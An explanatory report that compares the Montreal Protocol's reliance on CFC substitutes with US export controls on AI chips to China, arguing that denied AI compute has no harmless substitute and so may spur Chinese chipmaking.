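# The lack of a harmless substitute for AI compute, and whether chip export controls speed Chinese chipmaking

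## Ozone-depleting chemicals, AI chips and the limits placed on each

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI by limiting its compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models. Meanwhile, China has been making more of its own chips, most prominently the Ascend line, which the electronics company Huawei designs and the Shanghai manufacturer SMIC produces.

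The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It worked partly because users of those chemicals could switch to benign substitutes, which did the same job without the harm that led to the restriction. A country that cannot buy advanced AI chips seems to have no such substitute, and so has a strong reason to make the chips itself.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

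Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, they are barely toxic and they react with almost nothing. For much of the twentieth century manufacturers put them in refrigerators and air conditioners as the cooling fluid, in spray cans as the propellant and in plastic foam as the gas that makes the bubbles, and electronics factories cleaned parts with them. The same stability is what makes them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom loose. The chlorine then attacks ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms, in a cycle of two steps:

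Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and starts again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it into a different compound. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer and cataracts, and probably poorer harvests and fisheries.

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Thirteen years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, describes it as a modest first step. The 1987 text required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced the cut with a complete ban and covered more chemicals. The treaty also restricted trade in these substances with countries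 that had not joined, and threatened to ban trade in goods made with them, so that no country could profit by refusing to sign and continuing production. Within a decade CFC production and consumption had fallen by more than 80 per cent, by Dugoua's calculation. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined.

### What goes into an AI chip

Training or running an AI model mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip built for that arithmetic, with thousands of small calculating units that work at the same time. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, such as the H100 from 2022.

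A modern accelerator chip contains several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. The research group Epoch AI divides the accelerator into logic and memory. The logic die does the calculating. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it, with memory dies piled on top of one another to hold more data in less space. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries data between them over thousands of parallel paths. Joining these parts is called packaging, and a mistake at this stage can waste every good die in the package.

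A country with good logic dies but no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would still have poor accelerators. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers set by training) repeatedly, and if the data arrive too slowly, the calculating units sit idle. Memory has been falling further behind arithmetic speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled about every 1.4 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double.

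The logic die is made by a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The central step is lithography. A machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch the pattern into the surface, and the foundry repeats this for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A foundry without EUV can still print fine features by splitting one layer across several DUV exposures, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and has never sold one to China.

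Each generation of chip manufacturing is called a process node and is named with a length in nanometres, such as 7, 5 or 3. The number no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller one still means that transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, sit closer together. On the 3-nanometre process that Nvidia uses for its newest GPUs, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, roughly twice the density of SMIC's best process in mass production.

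A designer who cannot get denser transistors can use a bigger die, but lithography machines can print a single die of at most about 850 square millimetres. Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, becomes a problem well below that size. Defects fall at random across the wafer, so a large die is much more likely than a small one to contain a defect. Designers usually get around these limits by putting several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

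No single country does all of this at the frontier.

| Step | Leading suppliers outside China | Main Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei |
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None that makes EUV machines in volume |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | CXMT |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Domestic packaging firms |

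American firms also supply design software and many of the other machines in a foundry. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need an American licence before it goes to China.

### The controls since 2019

Regulators use a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to separate restricted chips from permitted ones. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing any chip's TPP by the H100's expresses it in H100-equivalents. Both figures are based on theoretical peak speed and leave out memory and software.

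The main steps were these:

- May 2019: the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.
- December 2020: the department added SMIC to the list, with a presumption of refusal for equipment needed only at 10 nanometres and below.
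- October 2022: the first rules for China as a whole covered both AI chips and chipmaking tools. They caught any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. The company then brought out downgraded chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same silicon with slower links or, in the H800, less capacity for high-precision arithmetic.
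- October 2023: new rules dropped the test of link speed, which put the A800 and H800 out of bounds, and added a test of performance per square millimetre of silicon. A trade law firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, gives the closing of loopholes as the purpose. Nvidia's next downgraded chip, the H20, was far slower at arithmetic.
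- December 2024: the controls reached memory sold on its own. The limit is two gigabytes per second of bandwidth for each square millimetre of the memory package, which in practice leaves the older HBM2 standard available and generally shuts out everything newer.
- December 2025: President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government.

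Export policy has changed direction within a single administration, which stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, let them resume that summer and was offering the much stronger H200 by the end of the year. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated the ratio in TPP between Nvidia's best chip at home and the best one it could export. It was 23.6 to 1 under the rules of early 2025 and 3.54 to 1 with the H200 permitted.

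The H200 decision became a regulation in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. Blackwell chips are well over the ceiling, so they still face a presumption of denial.

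In December 2026 that regulation is still in force, but few chips are shipping under it. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips in the H200 family to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Part of the obstruction had come from China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The American rules alone therefore don't show what Chinese companies can buy.

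Two days after Kress spoke, another rule took effect, aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that chips have been leaking to China through third countries.

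Congress may go further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, during which the administration could not allow them. None of the three bills was law yet.

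### Ending a use and denying one

Both sets of limits restrict trade in a product, but the similarity starts to weaken beyond that. The Montreal Protocol aimed to end the use of CFCs everywhere. A chlorine atom does the same damage whoever released it, so each country that gave up CFCs benefited when others did too. The rules for rich countries applied equally to the United States, which had pressed for them. Poorer countries had more time but were also expected to stop using CFCs. Countries outside the treaty could escape its trade restrictions by joining.

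The chip controls aim to deny a use to one rival while the country that imposes them carries on, whereas the Montreal Protocol sought to phase out CFCs in every country that joined. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the 2022 rules were meant to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips, to stop China designing and making such chips itself, and to keep it from developing its own manufacturing equipment. None of these aims requires anyone in the United States to use less compute. In its January 2026 regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the conditions on H200 sales should keep the receiving country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which limits China's position relative to America's and not the total. The agency's announcement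 of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), even commits the government to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes".

The second and third aims on the CSIS list bear directly on the comparison. The officials who wrote the 2022 rules expected China to try to make what it could no longer buy, so they restricted the tools and components. The controls therefore give China a motive to build its own chip industry while taking away some of the means. Does the lack of a harmless substitute for AI compute make the first effect stronger, so that the controls speed up the Chinese chipmaking they were partly designed to prevent?

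## How substitutes made the ozone limits workable

The substitutes available to CFC users in 1987, which matter for any comparison with AI chips, varied by use. Some users could switch at once and save money, while others needed chemicals that no factory yet made in quantity. Substitutes existed before the Montreal Protocol for some uses, and the treaty created them for others.

### What replaced CFCs in each use

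CFCs were easy to replace in aerosol cans, which were their largest use in the mid-1970s. The alternatives included pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and cans that used butane as the propellant. In 1975 the household-products company S.C. Johnson gave up CFC propellants, competitors followed, and American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. By the time US regulators banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, almost every American company had already switched, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. The alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry switched too. Most of Europe kept using CFCs, and European manufacturers denied that alternatives were available, although the sprays they sold in the United States contained no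 CFCs.

Solvents were easier to replace than the chemical industry expected. Electronics factories used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards after soldering, and DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, planned to sell them a new chemical for the same job. Instead of waiting for it, the factories switched to water-based cleaning or to soldering methods that left nothing to clean off. One environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe (*There's Money in the Air*, 1997) that a ban was plainly coming and the company preferred to move at its own pace. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business as a result.

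Makers of foam food packaging could use HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon that chemical companies already made on a large scale, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for fast-food containers in 1988. Replacing the gas in insulating foam was harder, because the gas stays in the bubbles and provides part of the insulation. Makers of this foam mostly turned to HCFC-141b, which had no record of commercial use.

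Refrigeration and air conditioning were the hardest uses of CFCs to replace. A refrigerant has to boil and condense at the right temperatures and pressures for years inside a sealed machine, and it must not poison anyone if it leaks. Chemists therefore looked for molecules similar in structure to the CFCs. CFC-12, the refrigerant in household refrigerators and car air conditioners, has one carbon atom, two chlorines and two fluorines. Replacing one chlorine with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which has no chlorine. Chemists had been patenting compounds in these two families since the 1930s, so they knew which families to search. The best match for CFC-12 was a slightly larger molecule, HFC-134a.

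A team of experts assembled by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 1987 that these chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram. Maxwell and Briscoe give a projected selling price of five to ten times that of CFCs. Even at ten times the CFC price, a refrigerator that holds 200 grams of refrigerant would cost only about three dollars more to fill. The larger expense was redesigning compressors and keeping old equipment running, and manufacturers could spread that over several years if governments gave them the time.

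Users could also waste less. The EPA's experts thought that containing, recovering and recycling refrigerants and solvents would be cheaper and quicker than using the new chemicals. In the long run, most users didn't need a close chemical relative of CFCs. According to Andersen and colleagues, only 15 per cent of former uses of ozone-depleting substances ended up with other fluorine compounds. The other 85 per cent went to different technologies, better containment or doing without.

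### DuPont and HFC-134a

DuPont began looking for alternatives to its Freon CFCs in the mid-1970s. It identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. It then stopped the search because new scientific reports had lowered the forecast loss of ozone from well over 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, the Reagan administration had little interest in further regulation, and the candidate chemicals were too toxic or too costly. Richard Heckert, who later chaired the company, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Refrigerator makers had no reason to pay several times as much for a chemical that did the same job.

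In 1985 British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effect of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September 1986, a year before the treaty, DuPont came out in favour of international limits. In a position statement that month, the company said that research in the 1970s had found alternatives for some uses of CFCs but not all, and that neither the market nor regulators had provided an incentive to commercialise them. It believed that with such an incentive, alternatives could be available in volume in roughly five years, the time needed to finish toxicity tests, build factories and adapt equipment. The forecast was good, as the first commercial plants for HFC-134a, one of the alternatives, opened around the end of 1990.

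Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont changed sides because it saw a better business in substitutes. The American aerosol ban had left CFC producers with too much capacity, and the price of CFCs had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes were difficult to make, so there would be fewer competitors and higher margins. But nobody would buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal, so only governments could create the market. DuPont wanted an international agreement so that its European rivals would face the same limits. Its executives gave a different account. In March 1988 an international scientific panel linked CFCs to ozone loss over populated regions as well as Antarctica, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making them. One official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. That may well be true, but by then the company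 had been moving towards substitutes for two years.

### The dispute over timing

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) writes that American industry shifted its position in 1986 "apparently" because of significant progress on safe substitutes. He argues more broadly that the United States supported the 1987 Montreal Protocol because it was cheap. The EPA estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion for the same cost. European officials at the time suspected American producers of having secretly developed substitutes. According to Dugoua, the economist Geoffrey Heal also holds that substitutes or a breakthrough came before the agreement.

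Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, remembered the opposite. In his testimony to the US Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005), he recalled that the governments of Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had dismissed the alternatives as nonexistent, too costly or unfeasible. He said the treaty then set off a "technological revolution" that changed whole industries within a few years. Benedick had an obvious stake in this version, and Dugoua points out that his book supports it only with articles from a newspaper and a trade magazine. Still, other reporting from the period matches his account. In August 1988, almost a year after the signing, The Christian Science Monitor ran an article headlined *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

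Part of this disagreement is about what it means for a substitute to have "existed". In 1986 DuPont had a promising molecule and a patented way of making it, but it lacked complete toxicity results, a full-scale plant and customers whose compressors would run on the new chemical. Sunstein doesn't really deny this, and he acknowledges in a footnote that the protocol may have forced the development of some of the technology. The remaining questions are how much of the work came after the treaty and whether it would have happened anyway.

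### Counting patents and articles

Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, tried to measure this. She took 14 molecules, all HCFCs or HFCs, that experts at the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from an industry-backed environmental study of December 1988 and two from histories of the period. She then searched the text of 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every name chemists use for these molecules, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mention at least one. She used the patents to measure invention and the articles to measure the growth of basic knowledge about how the molecules behave.

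The yearly counts are low and flat until 1987 and then climb steeply. Chemical research in general might also have been growing, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with molecules that the treaty did not affect. She chose these from a group that American law classes as hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. They have many industrial uses, often in the same fields as the CFC substitutes, but no connection with ozone. She dropped those with far higher counts than the substitutes and kept the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to that of the substitutes.

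The method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the substitutes' counts after 1987 and subtracts the change in the comparison group's counts over the same years. In simplified form, the equation for molecule *m* in year *t* is:

Count(m,t) = β × Substitute(m) × After1987(t) + molecule effect + year effect + topic controls + error

*Substitute* is 1 for the 14 candidates and 0 for the others, and *After1987* is 1 from 1988 onwards. The molecule effect controls for permanent differences between chemicals, and the year effect controls for anything that raised research on all of them at once. The topic controls come from software that sorts the documents' vocabulary into subjects, and they keep a boom in one branch of industry from being mistaken for an effect of the treaty. β is the extra number of documents per substitute per year that remains after these controls.

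The increase in patents was about 21 a year between 1988 and 1992, a rise of almost 400 per cent on the pre-treaty average of 5.4. The increase in articles was about 13 a year up to 1995, a rise of 576 per cent on the earlier average of 2.2. Patents for HFC-134a rose from roughly one a year to about 30. The difference from the comparison group became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles, about the delay one would expect if laboratories had changed direction after the signing.

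The percentages vary a little between versions of the paper. Dugoua's 2021 working paper gave 400 per cent for patents and 500 per cent for articles. The June 2023 version, dated three days before the *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted the paper, repeats those figures in its introduction but gives 576 per cent for articles in its results. The abstract of the 2025 journal version gives no percentages, but also says that the protocol increased science and innovation on alternatives.

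A bigger reason for caution is that nearly four in ten of the patents name more than one of the molecules, so counting by molecule counts some patents more than once. Dugoua's second method avoids this by treating the 14 substitutes as a single series. It compares that series with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of comparison chemicals that tracked it closely up to 1985, and estimates a rise of about 135 per cent for patents and 177 per cent for articles. These figures are safer to quote, and they still mean that work on CFC substitutes more than doubled.

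Patent records are strong evidence that companies were not secretly holding finished substitutes before the treaty, but weaker evidence against a few of them already knowing a good deal. Dugoua reasons that a firm with a finished product would have rushed to patent it before a competitor did once the treaty created a market. Monthly patent counts rose only gradually after September 1987, with no such jump, and firms with no earlier patents on the substitutes took out 43 per cent of the later ones. However, within weeks of the signing, DuPont and its American competitor Allied filed some patents that other inventors went on to cite heavily, so those two companies probably had a head start.

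Public alarm could also have caused the rise in patenting, since pictures of the ozone hole were widely seen by then. But six of the 14 molecules were used only in applications that consumers never see, such as industrial chillers and precision cleaning, and patenting rose sharply for almost all of those as well. The alarm was also less general than people now remember. Dialogue Earth describes an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems.

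The study cannot separate the effect of the treaty's signing in 1987 from the effects of the later amendments and the national laws that carried them out, and Dugoua deliberately counts all of these as part of the effect. The scientific findings of 1988 came in the same years and would have led any chemical company to expect tighter rules even without the treaty. The estimates therefore reflect the whole ozone regime and, partly, the science. They are still fairly decisive on the narrower point in dispute, because most of the inventive work came after 1987.

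### Why a modest treaty could lead to a ban

The amount of research that the Montreal Protocol prompted is a puzzle for economic theory. In a model that the economist Scott Barrett published in 1994, each country pays for its own cuts in pollution while every country shares the benefit, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. No world government can enforce a treaty, and the model predicts that many countries will join one only when cuts are cheap compared with their benefits, in which case they would have made most of the cuts anyway. Barrett treated Montreal as an example, and the EPA's figures fit well, since they showed the United States gaining enormously even if it acted alone. But if the treaty required only what countries were ready to do, it is unclear why it led to so much research.

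Dugoua argues that the cost of cutting pollution can fall as firms learn. In 1987 the first cuts in CFCs were cheap, thanks to recycling, less waste and a few ready substitutes, but later cuts looked expensive and uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values each kilogram of avoided CFCs at $4 and can replace the first half of its use for $1 a kilogram and the second half for $8. It will agree to a 50 per cent cut but refuse a ban. If firms learn enough while making the first cut to bring the cost of the second half down to $3 a kilogram, the country will accept a ban at the next meeting. Countries need only expect the first step to be cheap, but firms still have to do the research that lowers the cost.

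The treaty's progress from a partial cut to a full phase-out fits this account. Imperial Chemical Industries, the British producer that had led the resistance in Europe, came to see substitutes as a commercial opportunity. Maxwell and Briscoe report that by 1991 DuPont executives were encouraging the EPA to speed up the timetable. President George H. W. Bush soon moved the American deadline up from 2000 to the end of 1995. Falling costs were one reason, but Benedick credits the tighter limits mainly to evidence that ozone loss was worse than the models had predicted. That evidence raised the value of a ban while research was lowering its cost, and nobody has separated the two effects.

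### How benign the substitutes were

HCFCs were only partly successful as harmless substitutes. They contain chlorine, but their hydrogen makes them less stable than CFCs, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. HCFC-123 has less than 2 per cent of the ozone-depleting power of CFC-12. Regulators knew about the remaining damage from the start. In a draft assessment, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 1989) calculated what would happen if HCFCs replaced a fifth of CFCs.

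DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, and it warned Congress that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in them. The warning had some merit, because a company that expects a ban on a replacement has less reason to build a plant to make it, and its customers may then keep using the original for longer. Congress nevertheless limited HCFCs in 1990, with an eventual ban on HCFC-22, and in 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought all HCFCs under the treaty.

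HFCs contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to ozone, which was the main concern in 1987, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Weight for weight, HFC-134a warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as carbon dioxide over a century. CFCs are even stronger greenhouse gases, so the switch to HFCs reduced warming as well as protecting ozone, but growing demand for air conditioning threatened to cancel that reduction. So in 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extends the treaty to HFCs and obliges rich countries to cut HFC use by 85 per cent by 2036. Chemical companies now sell newer refrigerants, called hydrofluoroolefins, to replace some HFCs.

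For decades, the ozone regime relied on substitutes that were still harmful, but less so than the chemicals they replaced. This worked because each substitute filled the need until a better one was available, and because the treaty's members could add a chemical to the list of controlled substances when its faults became too serious to ignore.

### Uses with no replacement ready

The regime made exceptions for users who had no substitute by the deadline. The American aerosol ban of 1978 had already exempted "essential uses", and the Montreal Protocol did the same. The best-known beneficiaries were people with asthma. A metered-dose inhaler uses a propellant to carry an exact quantity of medicine into the lungs, so changing the propellant requires a new formulation and new clinical trials. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs for most purposes at the start of 1996, but governments could apply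 to continue production for inhalers on the grounds that health required it and no feasible alternative existed. Companies meanwhile worked on replacement propellants, and the most cited patent in Dugoua's collection is for an aerosol that combines HFC-134a with the asthma drug salbutamol. The last CFC inhalers left the American market at the end of 2013.

Methyl bromide was harder to replace. Farmers inject this gas into the soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds, and exporters use it to fumigate goods. It came under the treaty in 1992, and the parties later gave rich countries until 2005 to stop using it. But no single chemical did everything that methyl bromide did, and a substitute that worked for one crop and soil often failed for another. The parties therefore allowed "critical uses" where growers had no feasible alternative and would otherwise face serious disruption.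 Some Californian strawberry growers were still using the gas under this exemption in 2016. The phase-out has never applied to fumigation against quarantine pests.

These exceptions did not undo the treaty, because they covered a small and mostly shrinking share of the total. For most CFC use, governments in 1987 needed only a good prospect of substitutes, not finished products. Chemists knew which molecules to try, the largest producer thought it could deliver them in about five years, and refrigerator buyers would probably hardly notice the price. The treaty gave companies a reason to develop these substitutes.

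## Why denied AI compute has no harmless replacement

Chemists could replace CFCs because the properties that made them useful were different from the ones that damaged ozone. An AI chip's processing power makes it useful and also enables the uses that worry the US government. A replacement that works as well is therefore just as worrying, and a country cut off from foreign chips still wants the same processing power from another supplier.

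Writers on AI treaties have cited the Montreal Protocol mainly as proof that governments can agree to give something up. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to concentrate the most advanced AI research in one international body, mentions the shift from CFCs to safer HFCs. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher lists the CFC ban beside the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but warns the audience not to think of an AI treaty as normal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) addresses substitutes more directly, counting "identifiable alternative technologies" among the conditions for the protocol's success, but it attributes the greater difficulty of AI to the speed of development, the variety of actors and the competition between them. A reply to Dlal's 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum calls ozone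 an exceptionally easy problem, partly because substitution was so easy. Substitution took more work than that, since most of the invention came after the protocol was signed in 1987, but chemists already knew where to look for alternatives.

These comparisons are brief. The explanation below of why CFCs had substitutes and AI chips do not is this report's own argument, and the numbers in its worked example are invented.

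### Where the usefulness and the harm come from

CFC-12 cools a refrigerator because it boils at about −30 °C and absorbs heat as it boils. Its chlorine damages ozone, but many molecules without chlorine boil at similar temperatures. HFC-134a, for example, boils at about −26 °C, and a refrigerator designed for it keeps food just as cold with almost no effect on ozone.

An AI accelerator does the same arithmetic whether it is used to analyze X-rays or to find flaws in another country's software, so its owner can switch between the two without changing the hardware. American export law calls goods with both civilian and military uses "dual-use". *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) places commercial AI in that category, as a tool that can augment weapons systems. A Chinese chip that matched Nvidia's best would raise the same concerns in Washington, and a weaker one would raise less concern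 only because it was less useful for civilian and military work alike.

Chip design can separate some uses. Simulating a nuclear explosion relies on 64-bit arithmetic, while AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit units have become a lower priority in Nvidia's data-centre chips, so a designer can already offer a chip that is good for AI and poor for traditional weapons simulation. Such a chip might have been a fair substitute if simulation had been the only concern, but the controls are also aimed at AI. Separating training a model from running one is more promising, because the two need different things from a chip.

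### Who is harmed, and what people invent

A country that kept using CFCs raised its own people's risk of skin cancer, so its government had some reason to prefer a substitute even at a higher price. A Chinese company that trains a model on 10,000 H100s does no obvious harm to China. In Washington's view, the danger is to the United States and its allies, so Beijing has no reason to pay extra for a chip that Washington considers safe.

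This difference would shrink if advanced AI threatened everyone, including the country that built it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes it would, and proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict AI training on both sides. A government that believed this would have its own reason to accept less compute, much as governments had their own reason to give up CFCs. The present controls limit only the Chinese side and offer it no protection in return.

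The restriction also changes what people try to invent. The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when something a firm needs becomes more expensive, the firm looks for ways to use less of it or replace it. Dugoua builds on this theory of induced innovation, and a ban has the same effect as a very high price. The search for alternatives to CFCs led to recycling, water-based cleaning and other molecules. Chip restrictions lead partly to methods that need less compute, but the closest replacement for an AI chip is another AI chip, so they also lead to chips from suppliers that the United States cannot cut off. Steinfeld (2025) warns that the controls may defeat their own purpose by motivating the Chinese government and Chinese firms to invest in domestic technology, "including in directions the United States may not be able to control".

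Supporters of the controls, such as the Washington think tank FDD (2025), reply that Chinese companies have to rely on inferior chips and need more of them, along with more electricity and larger data centres, to reach the same performance. This would benefit the United States, because China would have less compute for as long as the shortfall lasted. But the Chinese-made chip would still not be a harmless substitute, because Chinese engineers are trying to remove the shortfall, whereas DuPont was not trying to put chlorine back into HFC-134a.

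### A worked example

Suppose a state values full access to the best foreign chips at 100, in whatever unit it likes, and has lost that access. It can build its own industry, which would provide 40 per cent of the service at a cost of 25:

0.4 × 100 − 25 = 15

Or it can buy a weaker product that the foreign government still permits, at a cost of 2. Call the share of the full service that this product provides *q*, and the chance that the supply continues *r*. The value of buying is then:

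100 × q × r − 2

| Permitted product | q | r | Value of buying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak, supply certain | 0.1 | 1 | 8 | Build (15) |
| Moderately weak, supply certain | 0.3 | 1 | 28 | Buy (28) |
| Moderately weak, even chance of losing supply | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13 | Build (15) |

Buying is the better choice whenever *q* times *r* is more than 0.17. Performance and reliability count equally here, so a seller who doubles the permitted chip's performance but halves the buyer's confidence in the supply does not make buying more attractive.

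The ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated between Nvidia's best chip at home and the best one it could export give a rough idea of *q* in practice. The early 2025 ratio of 23.6 to 1 gives a *q* of about 0.04, which is too low for buying to be the better choice even if supply were guaranteed. With the H200 permitted, the ratio of 3.54 to 1 gives a *q* of about 0.28, and buying is better if *r* is above 0.6. These figures probably understate what an importer can get, because they compare single chips at peak speed and a buyer can make up some of the difference by buying more chips.

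The example also treats building and buying as alternatives, but a real state can do both. If the two supplies add up, a state offered a moderately weak product with a guaranteed supply gets 30 from imports and 40 from its own industry at a total cost of 27, for a net result of 43, which is better than either choice alone. A good permitted product would then slow the home industry only by taking away customers, money or engineers that it needed. Refrigerants were different, because a refrigerator filled with HFC-134a has no use for CFC-12. Demand for compute has no such limit at the moment, and a company with 10,000 imported accelerators can usually find work for 10,000 more from Huawei.

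The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that allowing H200 sales helps Chinese companies make up for a shortage of compute in the short term, but does not appear to be changing China's drive to make its own chips.

Building also becomes more worthwhile over time. If experience raised the home industry's share of the service from 40 to 60 per cent at the same cost, building would be worth 35, more than even a certain supply of imports. A state that expects to learn may therefore start building even when buying would be the better choice in the first year.

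A harmless substitute for AI compute would have to provide a large share of the service, remove most of the risk and remain available. The last two requirements tend to conflict because sellers usually make compute safer for themselves by keeping some control over it, and buyers then have to worry about how sellers will use that control.

### Downgraded chips

A downgraded chip with a third of the speed provides about a third of the service and leaves about a third of the risk. HCFCs were also a stopgap for a restricted product, but they reduced the harm without giving up the service. HCFC-22 cooled a room perfectly well with about a twentieth of the ozone damage of the main CFCs.

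The buyer can also undo the reduction by connecting three times as many chips, though this takes more electricity and networking equipment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the export controls assume that buyers can be stopped from combining weaker chips but provide no way to stop them. The January 2026 rule for the H200 does limit the number of chips Nvidia can ship, but this restricts the total service as much as the total risk.

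Nvidia's other downgraded chips were weakened more selectively. The H800 had slower links to other chips, which matters most when thousands of chips train one model. The Chinese company DeepSeek partly worked around this in software. According to ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15 per cent, to manage communication between chips. The resulting cluster was usable for training.

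The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had faster memory than the H100, so it was well suited to running finished models. This comes closer to what the chemists achieved, because the chip could still run models but was much less useful for training them. However, developers now do part of their training by having a model produce many answers and rewarding the good ones, and a chip that runs models well is useful for that too.

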